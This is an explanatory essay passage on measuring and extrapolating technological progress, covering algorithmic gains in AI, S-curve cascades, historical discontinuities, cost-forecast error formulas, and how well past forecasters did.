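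Table multiplication has a similar gap between theory and practice. The ordinary method takes n³ steps for tables with n rows and columns. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) lists a method that takes just over n^2.25, one of hundreds of AI-generated results that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. For tables the size of Leiserson's, n^2.25 is 512 times smaller than n³. But the power has to be multiplied by a fixed number that differs between methods, and in the earlier record-holders that number was so large that, as far as Sherry and Thompson knew, nobody had implemented them. The new method probably has the same problem. Such large gaps are unusual, at least among textbook algorithms. Sherry and Thompson counted the actual steps for about two-thirds of their algorithm families, and in nearly all of them the theoretical gain was close to the actual one.

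### Algorithmic progress in AI

Researchers measure algorithmic progress in AI by choosing a score and estimating how much computation developers needed to reach it in each year. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* analyses an unusually clean case, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which contestants race to train a small language model to a fixed level of prediction error on eight H100 chips. The best time fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to about three minutes a year later. The chips stayed the same, so the fifteenfold gain came from software, though some of the tricks work only in this contest.

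Developers rarely retrain an old model with new methods just to see the difference, so most estimates are statistical. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted an equation to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. It related a model's prediction error to its size, its training data and the year, and they took the effect of the year as a measure of better methods. They estimated that the training compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a gain of 2.7 times a year. The uncertainty range for the halving time was 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over ten years, the gain would be about 340 times at the slowest rate in that range and about 100 million times at the fastest.

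In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the gain to particular inventions. They take Ho and colleagues' total for 2012–2023 as a factor of 22,000. When they trained small language models with and without the main improvements, the improvements together made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, but the improvements partly overlap. Including published estimates for other changes, such as better training data, raised the combined gain to a factor of about 76.

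Most of the missing gain appears only in larger models. Before 2017 the standard design for language models was the LSTM, which reads a text one word at a time. The transformer, which handles all the words of a passage in parallel, replaced it and is still the basis of leading models. Error falls faster with added computation in a transformer than in an LSTM, so the transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computation C:

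gain = k × C^d

Here k and d are constants. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. They calculate that, at that pace, the efficiency of new models relative to an LSTM rises by 63% a year even if nobody invents anything, which implies that d is about 0.35. The efficiency of the same models relative to an ordinary transformer does not rise.

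The other large change was in how developers divided their computation. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI advised using most of any increase to make models bigger. Two years later DeepMind found, with a model called Chinchilla, that the size of the model and the amount of training data should grow equally. The mistake cost little in small models but more in large ones. At the scale of 2023 the gains come out as follows:

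| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total (on a logarithmic scale) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| More training data for a given model size | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other improvements counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| **Together** | **about 3,360 times** | **100%** |

Ho and colleagues' total is still 6.5 times larger. The table leaves out gains from better data, which may explain part of the difference.

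The figure of 352 is extrapolated far beyond the experiments, whose largest model had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while leading models in 2023 had many billions. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning transformers than LSTMs, which may exaggerate the gap. Ho and colleagues had considered gains that grow with scale, but left them out because the effect looked small in their data. However, newer models were usually also bigger, so a statistical fit can hardly separate the effect of being newer from the effect of being bigger. The side-by-side experiments are better evidence that gains grow with scale, though the size of the effect remains uncertain.

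### What this means for extrapolation

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress has been more punctuated than the smooth estimates imply, with long periods of refinement between rare changes of design. The trend looked steady largely because spending on computation rose steadily, and each increase led to larger gains from the same few inventions. Anyone who extends the trend therefore assumes that computation will keep growing or that someone will find another improvement as large as the transformer. For a developer who stayed at a small scale, about 10^16 operations, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold over the whole period, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law.

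Hardware may also set the pace at which people find new methods. In *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson suggests that there are always plenty of good ideas for algorithms, but that most are too expensive to test until computers improve. That would explain why Grace found that software and hardware contributed similar amounts. It would also mean that a slowdown in hardware slows software some years later. The transformer fits this idea, since a researcher who had tried it only in very small models would have had little reason to be excited about it.

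Estimates for the years since 2023 differ too much to show a clear trend. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports an estimate that, after allowing for cheaper hardware, better algorithms cut the cost of running a model that reaches a given score on a test of graduate-level science questions 3.2-fold a year, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 6.8. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of about sixfold a year for modern models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the gain at 16- to 60-fold a year. Over five years, a threefold yearly gain compounds to about 240-fold, and a 60-fold yearly gain to nearly 800 million-fold.

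The highest figures measure how quickly the computation needed to reproduce an existing ability falls. MIRI fitted a line through the models that had reached each level of ability with the least training compute so far, and included the extra training that developers now give a model after its basic training. A developer who is catching up knows that the goal is possible and can train on a stronger model's answers, but the total excludes the computation that went into the stronger model. These figures matter a great deal to anyone trying to control who has an ability, but they are a poor guide to how fast the most capable models improve.

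New kinds of improvement have also appeared since the period Gundlach and colleagues studied. The largest is probably reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. They cite an estimate that reasoning was worth as much as a tenfold increase in basic training compute, though it requires more computation for every answer. Two such changes in about a decade, the transformer and reasoning, are too few to predict how often more will come.

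Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks forecasters can easily overstate the effect of scale. Scale greatly distorts measured progress when one compares today's methods with an LSTM from 2012, because training compute has grown so much since then. He guesses that AI companies compare new methods with those from a few months earlier, when models were nearly as large. If so, most of the progress they measure would remain even if compute stopped growing. He calls on the companies to publish those comparisons.

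## Does progress come smoothly or in jumps?

Engineers have replaced the basic technology of computing four times since 1900. On a chart of computing power per dollar, none of those changes stands out as a leap, although the line gets steeper. The usual explanation is that each technology follows its own S-curve, and the chart shows the envelope of those curves.

### The envelope argument

The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the argument its best-known form. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted how much computing speed $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation, in 49 famous calculators and computers of the twentieth century. These machines used five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays (switches moved by a magnet), vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Each technology improved exponentially until engineers had used up its potential. They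 shrank vacuum tubes, for example, until smaller ones could no longer hold a vacuum. Transistors, which work on a different principle, could shrink much further.

Kurzweil, in *One Half an Argument*, calls this a "cascade" of S-curves and expects it to continue because people have more reason to look for the next technology as the limits of the current one come into view. He therefore thought that Moore's law could end, by 2019 at the latest, without slowing progress in computing. Stine had reasoned the same way about vehicles forty years earlier.

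Under the law of accelerating returns, the growth rate itself should also rise, because engineers use each generation of tools to design the next and better tools attract more investment. On Kurzweil's chart, the doubling time fell from three years in 1910–1950 to two in 1950–1966 and one by 2001. It then lengthened, to about 2.5 years for AI chips since the early 2010s, so this part of the law has failed for price-performance.

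Gray also found an acceleration in data from the roboticist Hans Moravec and others, from a doubling every seven years before transistors to one every year after 1985. He credited the industry with inventing ways around each barrier, but he was more cautious than Kurzweil about the future, pointing out that bacteria in the gut can double every 20 minutes but something always stops their growth.

Gray and Kurzweil agree that computer performance rose, but not on how fast it rose in the early years. Over the forty years from 1910 to 1950, Gray's doubling time gives about a 50-fold gain and Kurzweil's about a 10,000-fold gain. They defined performance differently and chose different machines and periods. When the computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether Kurzweil had picked points to fit his curve, Kurzweil answered that more points only made the trend clearer, and that nobody would expect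 a machine of 1901 to beat one of 2001. His answer establishes that computers improved, but a forecast depends on how fast they improved.

### When the successor is late

A small example shows how much the argument depends on timing. Take three technologies that each follow the logistic formula with k = 0.3. Their ceilings are 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000, and they reach their midpoints in years 10, 30 and 50. The last column shows the total if the third technology arrives twenty years late:

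| Year | First | Second | Third | Total | Total, third one late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 0.3 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 50 | 25 | 6 | 81 | 75 |
| 20 | 95 | 474 | 123 | 693 | 570 |
| 30 | 100 | 5,000 | 2,473 | 7,572 | 5,106 |
| 40 | 100 | 9,526 | 47,426 | 57,052 | 9,749 |
| 50 | 100 | 9,975 | 500,000 | 510,075 | 12,548 |

If every successor arrives on time, the total grows roughly tenfold each decade, doubling every 2.7 to 3.5 years. On a logarithmic chart, its growth would look almost like a straight line. If the third technology is late, the total grows only 2.5-fold between years 30 and 50, instead of 67-fold, and does not reach 510,000 until year 70.

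In year 20 the two totals differ by less than a year's growth, so someone with only the data up to then could hardly tell whether steady exponential growth or a twenty-year plateau would follow. The same mechanism produces either outcome, depending on one date that the earlier data do not contain.

Trains, aeroplanes and rockets each arrived in time to keep the vehicle speed record rising, but nothing replaced the rocket. The Technium's *Plateau of Progress* describes a slide by George Whitesides, then chief executive of the space-tourism company Virgin Galactic, that shows top speeds climbing for two centuries and then going flat. Whitesides calculated that vehicles would reach the speed of light by 2060 if tenfold increases resumed, but Kevin Kelly bet against it.

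Kurzweil argued that transport had reached a plateau, the top of its S-curve, because telephones and computer networks had met most of the need for it, leaving little pressure to invent something faster. The growth of air travel counts against this. Airlines carried several times as many passengers in 2019 as in 1980, so people still needed to travel, but most would not pay what extra speed cost.

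A successor is more likely to arrive on time if several candidates are nearly ready. In the *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), Kurzweil counted at least twenty candidates to succeed Moore's law. He favoured carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon that can act as transistors, and expected engineers to build them up in three dimensions. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, he accepts that anyone who extends an exponential must check that such candidates exist and will not level off themselves.

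By that test, the sixth technology is already late. In 2019 researchers at MIT built a working processor from about 14,000 nanotube transistors, when ordinary chips had billions of transistors. Memory makers do now build chips in three dimensions, but they use silicon. Processors are still integrated circuits, and much of their recent progress has come from specialisation and lower-precision arithmetic, which designers can exploit only once.

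Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* applies the envelope argument to AI and expects any delay to be short. AI companies already have proposals for new designs, but little reason to risk trying them while larger language models keep getting better. If larger models stopped improving, the companies would try the proposals and resume progress after a few months. But the transformer's advantage over earlier designs was small in small models, so small-scale tests may not reveal which proposal will work, and testing many of them at full size would be slow and expensive.

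### Jumps in other technologies

Bridges, ships and explosives have longer records than computers. The research group AI Impacts searched such records for discontinuities to find out whether AI might make a sudden leap. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) covers 38 trends in 21 areas.

The researchers measured each jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a quantity had been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new machine takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in five years, a jump of 95 years. For a trend that grows exponentially with doubling time T, the formula becomes:

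jump in years = T × log₂(new value ÷ old value) − years since the old value

They found 88 jumps of at least ten years, 39 of which were worth a century or more. Many of those were in trends so patchy that a large surprise meant little. Only ten events caused a jump of over a century that clearly broke with the earlier trend:

| Year | Event | What jumped | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| c. 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of buildings | over 1,000 |
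| 1858 | *Great Eastern*, a steamship | Size of ships | about 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun, a German cannon | Altitude reached | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Length of a bridge span | over 100 |
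| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power per weight | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental missile | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| 1987 | A new ceramic superconductor | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) contained at least one such jump. The researchers had picked trends that seemed likely to jump, so they treat this share as an upper limit for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities* starts from a list of 50 technologies, 12 of which seemed to have had a big discontinuity. Its guess is that a closer look would confirm about four (8%), and that even this may be too high.

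The size of a jump also depends on the trend it is compared with. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But warships had been growing along a hyperbola, similar to Stine's speed curve, that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. By that trend, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. It lost money for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for four decades.

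AI Impacts found no jump equal to even ten years of progress at the previous rate in the trends closest to computing, which were the strength of chess programs, the capacity of communication links and the error rate of image-recognition programs. The last of these included AlexNet, the neural network that started the current wave of AI in 2012. However, measuring jumps in years of progress makes a large jump harder to achieve for anything that improves quickly. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to become four times as powerful for their weight, and the first nuclear weapons then multiplied the record by more than 2,000. For a quantity that doubles every two years, a 2,000-fold increase would count as only 22 years of progress, and a jump of a century would require a factor of about 10^15.

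### Why totals look smoother than their parts

A computer's speed depends on its transistors, memory, circuit design, compiler and much else. Suppose that ten such parts matter, and that each doubles the computer's speed at random moments, once in twenty years on average. In a given decade, any one part has a 61% chance of contributing nothing. Together the ten parts produce about five doublings a decade, and the chance of a decade with none is less than 1%. The buyer therefore sees steady improvement, even though someone who works on one part sees long waits and sudden breakthroughs.

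This is how gains in individual algorithms can be uneven while estimates for whole AI systems look smooth. The same applies to economic totals. Long Now (2005), reporting on a talk by Kurzweil, notes that the dot-com boom and bust are not visible in his curve of American online sales. Many firms failed, but their customers could buy from others.

Combining many improvements does not smooth overall progress when one of them supplies most of the gain, as the transformer did in language models between 2012 and 2023. Progress can also be uneven when the improvements depend on one another. For example, the end of Dennard scaling slowed gains in clock speed and energy efficiency together.

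Unlike a total, a record reflects only the leading technology, so it can jump when another technology overtakes the leader. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains the 1919 jump in transatlantic crossing speed this way. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 mph, roughly as fast as the best ocean liners of 1909, but it could travel only hundreds of feet. Aeroplanes then improved for sixteen years without affecting the Atlantic record, because none could fly the 1,600 miles. The first to do so crossed at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Anyone who had followed the range of aeroplanes would have seen the jump coming. Forecasters can therefore benefit from tracking technologies that are behind the leader but improving faster.

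### The complexity brake

Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves doubted that smooth curves for hardware could predict progress in science. Kurzweil had forecast that by 2045 machine intelligence would bring about the "singularity", a period of change too fast for people to follow. Allen and Greaves (2011), in *The Singularity Isn’t Near*, replied that this would require both faster computers and software based on a deep understanding of human thought. They argued that scientific understanding advances irregularly, with unpredictable insights between long periods of slow laboratory work. They also described a "complexity brake": the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further.

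A week later, Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil responds* that Allen seemed not to have read the 2005 book whose title he was parodying. On irregularity, Kurzweil compared technology to a gas, in which each molecule moves unpredictably but the pressure of the whole follows a simple law. He also argued that the brain cannot be endlessly complicated, because the genetic instructions for building the whole body, including the brain, fit into about 50 million bytes once repetition is removed.

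The gas comparison holds for measures like price-performance, to which thousands of teams contribute. It is much weaker for a goal that depends on one or two discoveries, because those are too few to average out. The 50 million bytes don't settle the question either, because a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* points out that Allen gave no measured rates of progress, so readers could not tell whether slow progress would still be fast enough by 2045. Bloom and his colleagues made one such measurement for chips, and found that keeping Moore's law going took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. That looks a lot like a complexity brake, but for decades the industry overcame it by hiring more people.

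Both sides expected the software to come from studying the brain, Kurzweil by reverse-engineering it and Allen and Greaves through a theory of cognition that they thought was far off. AI developers have since built systems that prove new theorems, such as the 3-SAT result, without either, mostly by training neural networks on more data with more computation. Allen and Greaves were wrong that such software had to wait for a deep theory of thought, but the few large changes of method did arrive irregularly, as they said breakthroughs would.

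### Milestones chosen with hindsight

Some arguments for acceleration rely on lists of great events instead of measurements. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber made such a list and then explained why readers should distrust it. The list starts with the first mechanical calculator in 1623. Babbage's programmable computer followed about two centuries later, the foundations of computer science and the first working programmable machines after another century, and the World Wide Web after another half-century, in 1990. If the gaps kept halving, the next revolution would have come by 2015 and all the others would come before 2040.

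Schmidhuber then imagines a historian in 1525 doing the same. Printing reached Europe around 1444, Columbus reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation began about 24 years after that. If each gap is half the last, the dates converge:

1444 + 48 + 24 + 12 + 6 + … = 1540

Schmidhuber suggests that people give about the same amount of memory to the last fifty years as to the hundred before them and the two hundred before those. A list of events made that way will show them speeding up towards the present, no matter when it is written. Such a list could have pointed to a culmination in 1540, which did not happen. Schmidhuber also admits a personal motive, since he was born in 1963 and would like to see the great event of 2040 himself.

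His forecast for 2015 has the same weakness. A sympathetic reader could match it with AlexNet in 2012 or the transformer in 2017, but a critic could say that neither compares with the Web. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) takes the singularity seriously but repeats Schmidhuber's warning about data selection in Kurzweil's charts. Lanier raised a broader version of the objection in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*. He suspected that one can always find exponential stretches somewhere in the history of evolution, even if they do not shape the whole.

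Kurzweil's milestone charts use logarithmic scales for both time and the gaps between events, and in response to a critic he concedes that extending them into the future is "utterly invalid". He still thinks they prove that change has sped up, but Schmidhuber's explanation would produce the same charts even if it had not. Measured series such as price-performance are much better evidence, because a machine's speed and price do not depend on how well people remember it.

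### Changes of pace

Grace found that sudden changes in the growth rate were common too. They occurred in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. With the new superconductor of 1987, for instance, progress sped up from 0.4 to 5.7 degrees a year. After the introduction of printing, the number of books produced in Western Europe doubled every 43 years instead of every 104, though there was no clear jump.

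Progress in computing has been punctuated in this sense, because each pace lasted a decade or more, long enough for people to mistake it for a permanent law. Progress on individual algorithms is also punctuated, since many go unimproved for decades. But price-performance as a whole has had no long standstills, since computing per dollar has risen in every decade for more than a century.

Smooth progress in the past doesn't make a trend safer to extend, either. The airspeed record rose from 1903 to 1976 with only one jump of more than ten years' worth of progress, when the British Fairey Delta 2 put it 19 years ahead of the trend in 1956. An American SR-71 spy plane set the record for jet aircraft in July 1976, at 2,193 mph, and no jet has officially beaten it since.

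## How far ahead can a technology trend be extrapolated?

The speed record for jets rose for decades and then stopped, while transistor counts have stayed close to their old trend for fifty years. Two cases are too few to show how often trends hold or how far off forecasts usually are. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, estimated this from the cost records of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and milk.

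### The error formula

They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it falls by a fixed amount, the drift μ, and also moves up or down by a random shock:

log cost this year = log cost last year − μ + shock

The volatility K is the typical size of a shock. In a random walk, shocks last, so if a silicon shortage makes solar panels 20% more expensive than expected this year, the forecast for later years rises too. Fitting a straight line to the whole record instead assumes that the cost will return to the line. The random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially for the next few years.

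To forecast h years ahead, one starts from the latest cost and extends the average rate of the past m years. The error comes from two places. The shocks of the next h years add up, which contributes K²h to the variance. The forecaster also has to estimate the drift from m noisy years, and a mistake in the rate grows with every year ahead, which contributes K²h²/m. Together:

variance = K² × (h + h²/m)

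The two parts of the variance are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the period the data cover. Beyond that point, uncertainty about the rate contributes more. With ten years of data and a thirty-year horizon, it accounts for three-quarters of the variance.

Suppose that the computing a dollar buys has grown with a drift of 0.4, which is 49% a year, and that K is 0.2. With 20 years of data, a forecast for 20 years ahead works out as follows:

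- central forecast: e^(0.4 × 20) ≈ 3,000 times
- variance: 0.2² × (20 + 20²/20) = 1.6
- standard deviation: √1.6 ≈ 1.26, which is a factor of e^1.26 ≈ 3.5

The gain has about a two in three chance of being between 840 and 10,600 times. This range is wide, extending a factor of about 3.5 either side of 3,000, but at this rate a factor of 3.5 takes about three years. A forecaster therefore knows roughly when computing will become 3,000 times cheaper, even though the gain by any given date is uncertain.

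### How well the method worked

Farmer and Lafond tested the method by hindcasting, which means using earlier data to forecast years that have already happened. They made 6,391 forecasts, each based on only six years of costs and looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, probably because shocks come in runs, with good years tending to follow good years. Their correction for this widens the band in the example from 3.5 times either way to about 5.5.

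The evidence is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests, because many of the forecasts overlap and Farmer and Lafond chose the size of the correction to match the same errors. But the pattern hardly changed when they dropped half the technologies at random. The errors also shrank when they used up to 16 years of past changes instead of five. If rates of progress changed quickly, adding older data would have made the forecasts worse, so most rates must be fairly stable over a decade or two. At horizons beyond 11 years, technologies improved slightly more slowly than forecast, though few records are long enough to test this.

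The table applies the corrected formula to their estimates for four technologies, looking 20 years past the end of each record:

| Technology | Fall in cost per year | Volatility (K) | Central forecast over 20 years | Band either way | Band in years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 0.24 | 22,000 times cheaper | 6 times | 4 |
| Memory chips | 36% | 0.38 | 8,100 times cheaper | 18 times | 6 |
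| Hard disks | 44% | 0.32 | 109,000 times cheaper | 16 times | 5 |
| Solar panels | 10% | 0.15 | 7 times cheaper | 3 times | 12 |

Technologies that improve faster are also more erratic. For a drift of 0.4, the typical K in the data is about 0.32, so the example's K of 0.2 was somewhat low.

Memory chip prices have since fallen much less than the central forecast. Between 2004 and 2024 the price of a gigabyte fell roughly a hundredfold after inflation, about one and a half standard deviations short of the predicted 8,100-fold drop. Solar panels, by contrast, cost less in 2024 than the roughly 27 cents per watt, in 2013 dollars, that Farmer and Lafond's trend implied.

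### Time or experience?

The method assumes that costs fall with time. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed that they fall with experience, by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six such formulas on 62 technologies. Wright's law forecast best, with a general version of Moore's law (a fixed percentage per year) close behind. A formula that combined the two matched past data well but predicted so badly that they dropped it. The choice of formula made little difference overall, since errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

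Wright's and Moore's laws give similar forecasts because production usually grows exponentially too. If cost falls as e^(−μt) and total production grows as e^(gt), then eliminating the time t gives Wright's law:

cost ∝ production^(−μ/g)

For example, if μ is 0.1 and g is 0.3, each doubling of production cuts the cost by 21%. As long as both trends are steady, we cannot tell from the data which one drives the other. The laws diverge only when production stops growing. If a factory makes the same number of units every year, each doubling of the total takes about twice as long as the last, so progress slows under Wright's law but continues at the same rate under Moore's. Nagy and colleagues had few cases of falling production to test this on.

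Wright's law also requires a forecast of production. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested the formula with the actual later production figures, which real forecasters have to guess, and even then it had only a slight advantage. According to pv magazine's *The future arrived early* (2025), the cost reduction per doubling has stayed fairly stable for solar panels and batteries, but energy forecasters often assume too few doublings and so predict costs that are too high.

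### What the error bars leave out

The formula treats a change of trend as a run of random errors in the same direction. Past breaks are included in the measured errors, so the band allows for breaks of the usual size, but some are larger. Extending the trend in clock speed for 20 years past its 2004 stall gives a processor running at about 640 gigahertz in 2024, when the actual figure was 6.2. If K was 0.2, the result was three standard deviations below the forecast even with the wider, corrected band, which should happen about once in 700 forecasts. Knowledge of the mechanism was a better guide than the curve, since engineers who understood leakage and heat had warned of trouble by 2001.

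Farmer and Lafond also selected their technologies with hindsight. They started with 66 and removed the 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. Someone making forecasts in 1970 could not have known to remove nuclear power, and American experts underestimated its cost by a factor of about three for decades. The data also exclude products that never reached the market, because they have no price record. The error bars are therefore based on technologies that succeeded, and a new technology may not succeed.

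A trend can also continue after it stops measuring what people care about. Nagy and colleagues point out that a transistor on a modern chip is very different from the separate component that buyers once paid for. The data count each television as one unit, however much the picture has improved. Hard disks may keep getting cheaper per gigabyte, but most laptop buyers no longer benefit, because their computers use flash memory.

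The timing of jumps in a single specification is especially hard to forecast. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) used 1.74 million records from two electronics distributors' catalogues to track specifications such as the clock speed of memory chips. They counted an advance whenever the leading products beat the previous best by more than about 26%. In 29 specifications they studied closely, 78% of the advances ended within a year. The first year also supplied 79% of the gain over three years, though that figure is high partly because every three-year period began with a year of large gains. They then tried to forecast the next advance in 204 specifications from past advances alone. Adding information about competing manufacturers and the range of products on sale did not improve the forecasts.

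### A forecast for 2047

Bell and Gray (1997), in *The Revolution Yet to Happen*, made a fifty-year forecast that is now more than halfway to its date. Gordon Bell had led research and development at the computer maker Digital Equipment, and both men then worked at Microsoft. They considered it "safe to predict" that the computers of 2047 would be at least 100,000 times as powerful as those of 1997. If growth continued at 60% a year, they would be 10 billion times as powerful. At constant rates, the two forecasts imply these gains by 2026:

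- 100,000^(29/50) ≈ 800 times
- 1.6^29 ≈ 830,000 times

The cautious forecast assumed growth of 60% a year until 2010, as the chip industry's roadmap projected, and only 16% a year afterwards, which comes to about a 4,700-fold increase by 2026.

Bell and Gray did not define "powerful", and the result depends heavily on the measure. These are approximate figures:

| Measure | Around 1997 | Recent | Gain |
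|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed, fastest Intel desktop chip | 300 megahertz | 6.2 gigahertz (2024) | 21 times |
| Capacity of the largest memory chip | 8 megabytes | 4 gigabytes (2023) | 512 times |
| Peak arithmetic, desktop processor | 0.3 billion operations per second | 2.5 trillion (2024) | 8,000 times |
| Fastest supercomputer | 1.07 trillion operations per second | 1.8 million trillion (2025) | 1.7 million times |

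Bell and Gray's chart used instructions per second, so desktop arithmetic is probably the fairest comparison. By that measure, progress has exceeded the cautious forecast but is about one-fortieth of what growth of 60% a year would have produced. Memory chips have doubled in capacity every three years, almost exactly the constant rate needed for a 100,000-fold increase by 2047. The roadmap that Bell and Gray relied on projected 8-gigabyte chips by 2010, twice the capacity of the largest chips in 2023.

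Supercomputers are ahead of even the optimistic path, but El Capitan, the fastest in 2025, cost roughly ten times as much as the fastest in 1997 and draws more than thirty times the power. It consists of thousands of linked computers. Bell and Gray had thought loosely linked computers were unlikely to suit scientific work, because the calculations require so much communication between machines.

Specialised chips also arrived sooner than forecast. In 1994 a computer needed seven hours to produce one frame of *Toy Story*, so rendering the film in real time would have taken a machine about 600,000 times as fast. That speed, 100 trillion operations per second, was forecast for about 2030, but a $2,000 graphics card passed it in 2025.

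Bell said his hardware forecasts had usually been too cautious and his software forecasts too optimistic. In 1960 he thought useful speech recognition was 20 years away, and it took almost twice as long. He had a trend to extrapolate for hardware, but for speech he had to guess how many problems remained.

### The records of forecasters

Forecasts about everyday life have a much worse record than cost trends, but their scores depend on who grades them. Ray Kurzweil graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and counted 115 as entirely correct and 12 as essentially correct, or 86% in all. In 2022, a critic graded a list of Kurzweil's predictions from Wikipedia and accepted only 7%.

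Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, asked volunteers to judge Kurzweil's predictions, which Kurzweil had also graded himself. The volunteers scored the predictions for 2009 well below Kurzweil's own figure, and found only about a quarter of his 1999 predictions for 2019 true or mostly true. Kurzweil and the volunteers used different lists, so their figures are not directly comparable. Leniency about dates explains little of the gap for 2009, since Kurzweil's score would still be 78% without the 12 predictions he rated "essentially correct". How generously each grader read the wording probably matters more.

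Some of Kurzweil's errors came from incorrect data. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. It was actually rising by about 0.3 years annually worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and the rise was not accelerating.

Other well-known futurists did no better under the same strict grading. The physicist Michio Kaku scored about 3% on the part of a 1997 book that the critic checked, and the business speaker Patrick Dixon scored 10%. People with detailed knowledge of one industry seemed to do better, but the critic picked them because he remembered them as good forecasters, so the comparison is weak evidence.

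Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reached a more favorable verdict in the same year. He commissioned a review of old predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Somewhat under half of the checkable predictions had come true, close to the 45% that Albright's judges gave Kahn and Wiener. Karnofsky judged the record of futurists to be "fine".

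*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* found that the magazine MIT Technology Review also did poorly at picking breakthrough technologies. The paper suggests watching how fast components such as chips and lasers are improving, instead of looking for scientific breakthroughs. That fits Albright's explanation of why the 1967 forecasts did best in computing.

### What to extrapolate, and how far

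The safest trends to extend are the costs of things that many firms already make in large numbers, measured in a unit whose meaning doesn't change, such as a watt or an operation per second. A forecast should cover no more years than the past data does. Even with a long record, there is little evidence on how accurate forecasts of more than 20 years are. A forecaster should also check whether the trend would reach a known physical limit within the forecast period, because the error formula doesn't account for such limits.

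Forecasting what people will use is harder. In 1975 Bell predicted that a computer system then costing $1 million would sell for $8,000 in 1997. He was right about the price but did not foresee that people would buy 100 million personal computers a year.

Forecasts of how much a technology will be used can be too high or too low, as solar power shows. In 2015 Farmer and Lafond noted that solar energy could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027 if it kept growing at its past rate, though they had not tested their method on production. An optimistic scenario from the International Energy Agency had solar panels generating 16% of the world's electricity by 2050. In 2025 solar power supplied less than a tenth of electricity and a much smaller share of all energy. Its growth has fallen far short of the earlier trend but will probably turn out to be much faster than in the agency's scenario.

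A technology's cost can keep halving, but its use follows an S-curve because it cannot supply more than 100% of a market. In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) found that fitted curves can remain biased towards a low ceiling even when 30% of the S-curve is visible.

*Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the spread of technologies by learning the usual shape of the S-curve from 120 mature ones, from canals to mobile phones. In tests on past data, its central forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the actual outcome, even when a technology had reached only 5% of its eventual use. But the database includes only technologies that completed their S-curve. Concorde would be excluded, for example, but a forecaster in 1976 could not have known to exclude it. Even for solar power, which is already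 well established, the paper's 90% range for 2050 runs from 18 to 290 trillion kilowatt-hours a year, a 16-fold spread.

Most buyers also do not need the best product available. In the typical specification that M'Hamdi and Jeong studied, only about 1.5% of products came within 25% of the leading level. They counted catalogue entries, not sales, but manufacturers would be unlikely to keep offering so many slower or smaller parts if nobody bought them.

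Whether people will use a technology also depends on more than its cost. A flying car, for instance, has to be affordable, quiet, safe, legal and easy to fly. If each condition independently had an 85% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all five would be about 44%.

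## How fast is the computing behind AI growing, and what could slow it?

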